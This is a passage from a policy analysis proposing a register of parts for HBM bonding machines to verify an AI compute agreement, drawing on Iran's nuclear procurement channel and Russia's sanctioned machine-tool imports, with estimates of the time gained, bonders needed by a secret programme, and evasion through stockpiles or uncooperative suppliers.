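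The tracking itself seems to have caused little delay. Iran had a larger assembly centre that, according to the Institute, could complete several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, but an explosion wrecked it in July 2020. Sabotage therefore probably slowed production more than counting parts did. The deal's limits also caused delay while Iran kept to them, and the count gave other governments reason to believe it was doing so.

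### How the procurement channel worked

The deal handled imports separately, through what diplomats called the procurement channel. The channel covered equipment and materials on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, and anything else the seller's government thought might contribute to forbidden work, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel* from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Many of these goods also had ordinary industrial uses.

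A government that wanted to allow a sale submitted a proposal to the Security Council. The Council passed it to a commission of the deal's members, whose Procurement Working Group reviewed it. The commission had 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, to make a recommendation, which took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five more working days. An Iranian authority had to sign a certificate stating what the goods were for. Working-group rules published by the EEAS (2016) gave this task to Iran's atomic energy organisation for nuclear purchases and allowed the IAEA to attend part of the meetings as an observer.

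The first 16 proposals included machine tools, a coordinate measuring machine, frequency changers, capacitors and carbon fibre, and about two-thirds came from Germany. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* adds that some proposals appeared to involve equipment that Germany had refused to sell before the deal. These goods, including the measuring machine and its encoders, are much more like bonder parts than rotor tubes are.

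By December 2024, five countries had submitted 52 proposals. The channel had approved 37 and rejected 5, and the governments had withdrawn the other 10. Frazier gives an average processing time of 50 calendar days, which is about the longest that the rules allowed for a normal review (35 working days, or 49 calendar days). That delay would be tolerable for a machine tool ordered months in advance, but not for a spare part that a factory needed to restart production.

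The flow of proposals dried up long before the channel closed.

| Date of report | New proposals | Countries proposing |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 13 | 3 |
| Late 2018 | 5 | 1 |
| Late 2020 | 3 | 1 |
| Late 2022 | 0 | – |
| May 2025 | 0 | – |

The figures come from half-yearly reports to the UN Security Council (2018, 2020, 2022) and a Security Council document from later in 2018. The last row is from the *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (UN Security Council, 2025). By then the working group had met 99 times and had nothing to review.

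The drop in proposals came after the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A European toolmaker that sold to Iran then risked losing American customers, even if the Council had approved the sale. The drop is therefore poor evidence that Iran needed fewer foreign parts.

The channel also had no good way to find purchases that nobody declared. The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement* criticised the UN and the IAEA for relying on weak self-reporting, and called on allied intelligence agencies to do more to detect such purchases. The working group could reject a suspicious sale only if a government had submitted it, and a government that suspected the sale would probably have refused it anyway.

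### After UN sanctions returned in 2025

Britain, France and Germany moved to restore the old UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the Security Council failed on 19 September and again later that month to pass a resolution that would have kept the sanctions relief in place. Under Resolution 2231, the return of sanctions also ended the procurement channel.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions are back. Russia argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The channel depended on that resolution, so it has ended whether or not the sanctions are back.

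In September 2026, the UN committee that should oversee sanctions on Iran had no chair (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Its panel of experts had no members because the Security Council could not agree whom to appoint. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The British government says every country must still apply the sanctions (Newsroom America, *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States wants a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

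Inspectors have also lost much of their access in Iran. They have not returned to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

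The places inspectors have never seen include a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. An unbroken count of rotor parts would at least have set an upper limit on the number of centrifuges there.

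### Imported parts in Russian machine tools

Arms factories use large numbers of machine tools, which cut or grind metal into precise shapes. A computer numerical control (CNC) machine is a machine tool that runs automatically. Its controller does much the same job as the motion controller in a bonder. The moving parts run on hard steel rails called guides, and a spindle turns the cutting tool or the workpiece.

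Russia can assemble such machines but makes few of them. Foreign machines accounted for 98.3 per cent of its market in 2024, according to a consultancy quoted in the Russian news report *Импортозамещение на «бумаге»* (2025). Even the remaining 1.7 per cent is not wholly Russian. United24 Media's *Russia talks self reliance* reports that the head of a Russian electronics company said many domestic machine tools were assembled from foreign parts.

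According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Lagging Production of Machine Tools and Parts Plagues Russian Military-Industrial Complex*, Russian arms makers bought equipment before 2022 from countries including Germany, Japan, France, Italy, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, German deliveries almost stopped and Japanese deliveries fell to about a tenth of their previous level. South Korean deliveries rose in 2022, then dropped in 2023 as sanctions tightened.

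China became Russia's main foreign supplier of machine tools. Its share of Russia's foreign machine tools rose from 20 per cent before the invasion to 62 per cent at the end of 2022 and 71 per cent in 2024, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025). The Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a research group, estimates that China supplied 80 to 90 per cent of imports in 2023 and 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. The estimates may differ because Chinese companies also resell machines made elsewhere, which analysts might count under either the maker's country or the country that shipped them.

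China's rising share does not prove that it replaced everything Russia lost. Suppose Russia used to buy 100 machines a year, 20 of them Chinese. If it still bought 20 from China but only 12 from everyone else, China's share would rise from 20 to about 62 per cent, even though Russia had lost two-thirds of its supply. Ukrainian defence intelligence reports that Russia increased its purchases from China in 2024, so China appears to have replaced some of the lost supply, though not necessarily all of it.

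Figures on parts are scarcer. Russia imported CNC machines and components worth at least 6.4 billion roubles ($68 million) in 2023, according to IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024), an investigation based on customs data. The real total is probably much higher, according to Euromaidan Press' *Istories*, because records are incomplete and some imports are wrongly described. China supplied half or more of the machines and components, followed by Taiwan and South Korea, according to Kyiv Post. By the end of 2022, China also supplied more than half of spare parts.

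These totals do not list encoders, guides or spindles separately, because customs codes tend to group them with other goods. Taiwan makes many linear guides, so they may make up part of its trade, but the figures are not detailed enough to confirm this. Russia has at least one encoder maker of its own, SKB IS in St Petersburg.

### Western controllers inside Chinese machines

The evidence on controllers is better. Chinese machine tools sold to Russia carry German and Japanese controllers from Siemens, HEIDENHAIN and Fanuc, according to Ukrainian defence intelligence cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases imports of machine tools*. United24 Media's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* notes that most countries rely on a handful of companies for these systems. China has therefore replaced Western suppliers of whole machines faster than it has replaced suppliers of the most specialised part inside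 them.

The main reason seems to be that Russian operators know the Western systems and engineers have written most of their programs for them. China has its own controller makers, such as Huazhong CNC and GSK, so Russia could probably have switched with some difficulty. IStories reports that training a CNC operator takes roughly a year. Retraining an experienced one on a different controller should take less. The Western systems' market dominance therefore doesn't show that they would be hard to replace.

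Western governments struggled to track these controllers because the first sale was legal. According to ZN.UA's *Machine tools for Iskanders*, a civilian Chinese toolmaker in good standing can buy a German controller and build it into a machine, which then counts as Chinese. China does not apply the sanctions on Russia, and its machine-tool market is too large for Siemens or Fanuc to abandon willingly. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia circumvents Western sanctions for production of military technology*, one contributor called on the controller makers to track their final customers. The makers could do more, since some Japanese companies already fit machine tools with a device that locks the machine if its owner moves it, until the maker's staff unlock it.

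### What outsiders detected in Russia

Ukrainian defence intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, according to StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group. About 80 per cent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion, and the other 280 or so after it. The agency found the machines too late to prevent most of the purchases, and a well-maintained machine tool can work for decades.

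The largest group of machines came from the German-Japanese company DMG Mori, which once had a factory in Russia. Some of those machines may have been assembled in Russia from imported parts, so a record of exported machines would have missed them. Such a record would also miss a bonder assembled in China from imported parts.

Customs data also revealed the middlemen. Ukrainian analyst Olena Yurchenko told reporters quoted by Kyiv Post that at least 190 of 210 Russian importers of machine tools had worked with defence companies. Investigators can watch 210 companies far more easily than thousands of machine controllers, although new importers can replace those that investigators identify.

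It is unclear how much the restrictions delayed Russian factories. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the restrictions severely reduced Russia's access to critical parts from its usual suppliers, while bne IntelliNews' *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions* describes a growing domestic industry. The Kalashnikov group has also reported rising lathe production. Both accounts can be right, because the Russian industry started so small. If domestic makers with 1.7 per cent of the market increased their sales by half, they would still have only about 2.5 per cent.

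Most published estimates of Russia's dependence come from Ukrainian agencies and media, which have an interest in tighter sanctions. Russian toolmakers complain mainly about cheaper machines from China, India and Turkey. Restrictions on Western machines gave them limited help because Chinese companies won most of the customers.

### How closely bonders resemble either case

| | Rotor parts in Iran | Controllers in Russia | Encoders in Chinese bonders |
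|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of the monitored state | Until February 2021 | None | Required for inspections |
| Suppliers | Iran itself | A few large companies, plus Chinese makers | Mainly Germany, Britain and Japan for the finest |
| Ordinary trade | Almost none | Very large | Very large |
| Other uses | Almost none | Most automatic machine tools | Many kinds of precise machine |

An AI agreement would start with China's consent, as the Iran deal started with Iran's. That consent could be fairly durable, since Iran kept the monitoring going for nearly three years after the United States left the deal. But Iran then needed only eight days to end the monitoring, and it held most of the later evidence. Records of encoder sales would be safer, because German, British and Japanese companies would still have them if China withdrew.

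Russia lost most of its supply of German and Japanese machines but found a replacement within a year because China, a far larger industrial power, was willing to sell. China has no neighbour that could do the same for it. If all the main encoder-producing countries joined the agreement, Chinese bonder makers would have to rely on domestic companies or the few foreign ones outside it. That would put China in a position closer to Iran's. Iran took about a decade to go from its first serious work on the IR-1 centrifuge in the late 1990s to running thousands of centrifuges. China would probably need far less time, because it has a much stronger industry and already makes encoders.

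The comparison with Iran fails for ordinary trade, which would generate far more applications. The procurement channel handled about six proposals a year. The 1,400 hybrid bonders in Besi's forecast for 2030 would use 14,000 encoders at ten each, which would require 140 applications a year if each application covered 100 encoders. If those encoders made up 6 per cent of the market, as in the earlier estimate, and every other buyer had to apply too, reviewers would face more than 2,000 applications a year and would have to answer each one quickly enough to keep ordinary factories supplied.

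Inspectors in Iran also benefited from tracking more specialised parts. An undeclared rotor tube was suspicious wherever they found it, while an undeclared encoder in a Chinese factory might belong to a grinding machine. Inspectors in Iran could even track the equipment that shaped the tubes, but tracking the equipment used to make encoders would be less useful because photomask makers already own suitable tools. The bonder parts closest to a rotor in specialisation are complete bond heads and calibrated multi-axis encoder units.

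## A register of bonder parts and the time it could buy

No published proposal describes a register of bonder parts in detail. The closest is Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of mechanisms, which includes a registry of chip-production sites, a documented chain of custody for components, and inspections of chip plants with inventory audits. The scheme below applies these ideas to bonder parts. The choice of parts, the rules on serial numbers and spares, and the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

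### What the register would record

| Element | What it would record | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier declarations | Production sites and every sale of a listed part | Published for the chip supply chain in general |
| Serial numbers | Which unit went to which buyer | Illustration |
| End-user statements | The factory or machine the part is for | Existing export-licensing practice |
| Service and calibration records | Where a machine is and how much it has worked | Illustration |
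| Spare-part returns | The worn unit handed back for each replacement | Illustration |
| Inspections of bonder factories | Parts in stock, in machines and missing | Adapted from proposals to inspect chip plants |

The list of parts should be short. In a letter quoted by the industry website SemiWiki, US lawmakers urge the administration to press allies to control every chip-tool component that China "cannot produce indigenously". That rule may suit a ban, but a register also needs parts that inspectors can trace and that few other industries buy. The best candidates are multi-axis encoder units, complete bond heads, fast ceramic heaters, piezoelectric fine stages and motion controllers. Single encoders are harder to judge because they may be slow to replace, but many industries buy them.

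Suppose a bonder factory declares that it received 400 encoders in a year. It shipped 36 bonders with ten encoders each, has 30 encoders in its storeroom and sent back 6 faulty ones:

400 − 360 − 30 − 6 = 4 missing

A storeroom can lose four encoders in a year by accident, and four are too few for a bonder that needs ten. But the register would add up the losses from year to year. After three such years, 12 encoders would be missing, enough for one machine.

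The buyer would also sign a statement naming the factory or machine that will receive each part. Such statements are easy to falsify. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. McGuire names a Chinese company, GTX Semiconductor, as a front for getting round restrictions on its parent organisation. The statement would still give inspectors an address to visit, and a false one would be evidence of a violation.

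Calibration also produces records. Besi offers a temperature sensor that engineers can carry between thermocompression machines, and the factory's computers can read the machine's monitoring results through a standard interface. The register could collect the date of each calibration and the number of dies the machine has placed since the last one.

Engineers from the toolmaker also visit regularly, and chipmakers depend on them. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) reports that Hanmi pulled its service teams out of SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, after SK Hynix ordered bonders from a rival. Service visits would reveal much less about a bonder assembled in China, because its Chinese maker would maintain it, and a German company that supplied its encoder might never see the part again.

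A supplier could require customers to return each worn part before it ships a replacement. Suppose a factory has 50 declared bonders with two heads each, and each head's heater lasts a year. The factory should need about 100 heaters a year. If it orders 130, the other 30 could keep 15 undeclared bonders running. The factory might return worn heaters from those bonders too, so the supplier would have to check that each returned heater's serial number belonged to a declared machine.

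Inspectors at the bonder factories would count parts and open some of the finished machines. If 10 of 100 bonders contained undeclared parts, opening 20 at random would reveal at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. They would also notice when a domestic encoder first appeared in regular production, a sign that tracking foreign encoders would soon stop being useful. But a government that wanted to hide its progress could reserve the domestic encoders for secret machines.

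### The slowest part sets the delay

A state can build bonders outside the register only when it has a working design and an untracked source of every part. The time that the register adds is therefore:

gain = year the slowest tracked part is ready − year the bonder design is ready

If the result is negative, the gain is zero. Suppose a state will have a design that works with imported parts in 3 years, a domestic heater in 4 and a domestic encoder in 5. The register gains 5 − 3 = 2 years. Tracking heaters alone would gain one year. Tracking both parts gains no more than tracking encoders alone, since the state has to wait for the encoder in either case.

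Nobody knows these dates in advance, which is a reason to list both parts. Suppose the encoder is equally likely to take 3, 5 or 7 years, and the heater 2, 4 or 6, independently. Tracking encoders alone then gains 2 years on average, while tracking both gains about 2.6 because the heater sometimes takes longer.

Delays elsewhere in the supply chain can reduce the time gained. A bonder cannot make HBM without good memory dies. If the state in the first example will not have those dies until year 4, the register delays its HBM by only one year, from year 4 to year 5.

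China may be in this position. CXMT, its largest memory maker, planned in October 2026 to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, according to Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. At SK Hynix, about 70 per cent work. A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Neither report shows how many of CXMT's failures happen during bonding. If most come from the memory dies, delaying Chinese bonders would not delay much HBM for now.

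A hidden stock of parts also shortens the delay. Suppose the state put aside 1,000 imported encoders before the register began, enough for 100 bonders at ten per machine. Those bonders would not have to wait for the domestic encoder, but they would still have to wait until year 4 for the heater, so the delay would fall from two years to one. If the state had also hidden 200 heaters, two per machine, and some spares, those bonders would face no delay. Any further bonders would still have to wait until year 5. Whether that matters depends on how many bonders a secret programme needs.

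### How many bonders a secret programme needs

HBM has limited Chinese production of AI chips more than the processors have. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called it the bottleneck, and the research group Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for 2026. A secret programme would therefore need its own HBM or a way to divert some.

Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash* gives 8 to 12 bonding steps per stack. The newer HBM4 standard allows up to 16 dies, according to ASMPT. The estimate below uses 12 bonding steps.

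Published speeds are mostly best cases. Besi lists up to 1,000 dies an hour for its two-head machine, which is the top of SemiAnalysis's range for advanced machines in general. Spirox lists 1.8 seconds per die for Toray's machine, or 2,000 an hour, excluding the time for finding the marks, bonding and releasing the vacuum. An average of 250 dies an hour throughout the year allows for slower cycles and stoppages. At that rate, one bonder places 2.19 million dies a year, enough for 182,500 stacks before counting any failures.

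Two million stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. That is about seven or eight stacks per processor. Epoch AI puts the arithmetic performance of the newer Ascend 950DT at roughly half that of Nvidia's H100. A hypothetical processor with eight stacks and half the H100's arithmetic performance would use 16 stacks per H100-equivalent.

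| Computing power made per year | Good stacks needed | Bonders at 25% yield | Bonders at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 160,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1.6 million | 36 | 13 |
| 880,000 H100-equivalents | 14.1 million | 309 | 111 |

The 25 per cent column uses the middle of CXMT's range and the 70 per cent column uses SK Hynix's figure. Both count every failure as occurring after stacking. This overstates the number of bonders, because a factory can discard many bad dies before then. Mounting the finished stacks and processor dies on their base would add less than a tenth to the work. The last row matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026, though half of those processors use a different kind of memory.

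Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million processors in 2026. If each has eight HBM stacks and the yield is 70 per cent, making them would take about 370 bonders. Toolmakers sold 152 HBM bonders in 2024 alone, according to MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, so the estimate seems to be of the right order of magnitude, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Even the smallest programme in the table would matter strategically. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows no more than that for one training run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres of more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents but might miss smaller ones. A single bonder would need about two days to do the bonding for 16 H100-equivalents, the number above which the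 draft treaty requires monitoring.

These numbers of machines are small by the industry's standards. According to TrendForce (2026), SK Hynix ordered about 15 bonders from Hanmi in June 2026, and Micron had reportedly ordered around 50 the year before. The machines in either order could supply 100,000 H100-equivalents a year at SK Hynix's yield.

The hidden stock of 1,000 encoders is far larger than a secret programme needs. It would equip 100 bonders, which at a 25 per cent yield could stack the memory for about 285,000 H100-equivalents a year, a third of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A secret programme with four bonders would need only 40 encoders.

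### Finding a few parts in a large market

Suppose the world buys 500,000 encoders of a suitable grade each year. The hidden stock of 1,000 encoders would be 0.2 per cent of one year's sales, or 0.04 per cent of each year's sales if the state collected them evenly over five years.

Inspectors could ask randomly chosen buyers to show them their encoders. They would need about 1,500 checks for a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the 1,000 hidden encoders, which is feasible. But honest buyers also scrap, resell and lose track of encoders. If 1 per cent of ordinary encoders were missing for these reasons, inspectors making 1,500 checks would find about 15 innocent cases and 3 from the hidden stock.

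Software that looks for suspicious orders has the same difficulty. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of the diverted encoders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

950 ÷ (950 + 4,990) ≈ 16%

About five in six alarms would be false. The table applies the same error rates to rarer parts. All its sales figures are assumptions.

| Part | Yearly sales | Units for 100 bonders | Share of sales | Random checks for a 95% chance | Alarms that are correct |
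|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single encoder | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | about 1,500 | 16% |
| Fast ceramic heater | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | about 150 | 66% |
| Multi-axis encoder unit | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | about 75 | 80% |
| Complete precision stage | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | about 60 | 83% |

The advantage of checking rarer parts is larger when the programme is small. If a programme had four bonders, inspectors would need about 37,000 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of selecting one of its 40 encoders. Its four stages would also be hard to find by sampling, but only 2,000 stages are sold a year, so inspectors could check every one.

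The easiest parts to find are often the easiest to replace. Yinguan already makes complete stages in China, so even a perfect record of imported stages might add no time. Specialised heaters are a better compromise if Chinese companies still cannot make fast ones that last. Multi-axis encoder units would be better still if bonders need them. A hybrid bonder might need them, but a thermocompression bonder can work with single encoders.

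Other evidence may be better than a count of parts for detecting a very small programme. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching for the construction of new chip plants, but four bonders could fit in an existing clean room. Their operators would still need trained engineers and millions of memory dies. The whistleblower programmes and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues describe could reveal the engineers' work, and an audit of memory plants might reveal the missing dies.

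### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a government that expects a register can stockpile parts before it begins. The Decoder reported that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the start of American limits in December 2024. That was more than half of China's stockpile of 13 million. Stockpiling a thousand encoders would cost only about $2 million at the price assumed earlier.

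Factories use up HBM, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei exhausts its stockpile during 2026. A stock of encoders would last much longer. Instead of waiting for them to run out, governments could build the register from suppliers' old sales records and test certificates, then ask the largest buyers to show where the encoders are. This would work best if suppliers secured their records before anyone announced the register. The register would still have gaps where buyers had honestly resold parts years earlier.

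Whole bonders are a more urgent gap. TrendForce reported interest in Hanmi's machines from Chinese memory companies in 2025, and four undeclared imported bonders could run the smallest programme without any domestic parts. An agreement should therefore count existing bonders before encoders. Tracing bonder sales is manageable because toolmakers know most of their customers and sell only a few hundred machines a year.

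A state could also take encoders from other machines. Getting forty encoders would mean stripping about 14 three-axis measuring machines, which a large industrial country could easily spare. Listing assemblies that ordinary machines do not contain would help, because engineers would have to adapt a mixture of scales and scanning heads to do the same job. The extra work would be a minor problem for a programme of four bonders but a serious obstacle for one of a hundred, which would have to strip more than 300 measuring machines.

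CXMT's plans show that a Chinese manufacturer will accept a low yield when memory is scarce. A state might likewise accept worse parts and throw away more stacks. However, the risk of a misplaced die compounds quickly in a tall stack. If a joint tolerates errors up to the machine's 3-sigma figure, 99.7 per cent of dies are placed accurately enough and 97 per cent of 12-die stacks succeed. With the same tolerance, if the errors grow by half, those figures fall to 95 and 57 per cent. If the errors double, only 18 per cent of stacks succeed.

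This reply is strong for the machine as a whole but weak for any one part. In the earlier error budget for a hybrid bonder, the encoder's error would have to nearly triple before the total grew by half. Thermocompression tolerates far more error. If yield fell from 70 to 25 per cent, a programme would also need 2.8 times as many memory dies, and the smallest programme would use about 7.7 million a year. At an assumed 500 dies per wafer, that is about 15,000 wafers, which a large memory plant can process in about a week. Inspectors would need good access to the plant's records to notice these wafers.

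Publishing a list of tracked parts might speed up substitution by showing a government what to develop first. In the earlier example, finishing the encoder a year early would cut the gain from two years to one. But Chinese toolmakers already know which parts they import, so they would learn little from the list. They would also have little reason to switch while the register blocked no sales. Inspectors could review the list yearly and drop parts that had become common.

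If China agreed, its own encoder and heater makers could also report their sales, as Iran reported the rotor parts it made. The register would then still be of some use after Chinese parts replaced imported ones, but it would depend entirely on access inside China.

Companies would object to losing commercial secrecy. Encoder makers do not want rivals to learn who buys from them, and bonder makers do not want foreign engineers inside an unreleased machine. The register would only have to list each part's type, serial number, holder and date. To keep even those private, each supplier could store its own list and give inspectors a short mathematical fingerprint of every entry. Inspectors would then ask to see particular entries, and any the supplier had altered would not match their fingerprints. Inside a bonder, covers could hide everything except the serial numbers, much as inspectors under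 nuclear arms treaties have accepted covers over warheads.

Uncooperative suppliers would be harder to deal with. A company with 10 per cent of the assumed encoder market sells 50,000 a year, enough for 5,000 bonders, so if it stayed outside the register it could supply any secret programme many times over. Inspectors could still record its encoders when they arrived at declared bonder factories, but would miss any sent to undeclared ones. Members' most practical response is to buy listed parts only from companies that report. Most encoder makers would lose far more from exclusion than they could earn from a secret bonder programme, whose four machines would need about $80,000 worth of encoders. A state-owned supplier might not care about the lost sales, and if it could make good enough encoders, tracking other companies' encoders would gain no time.
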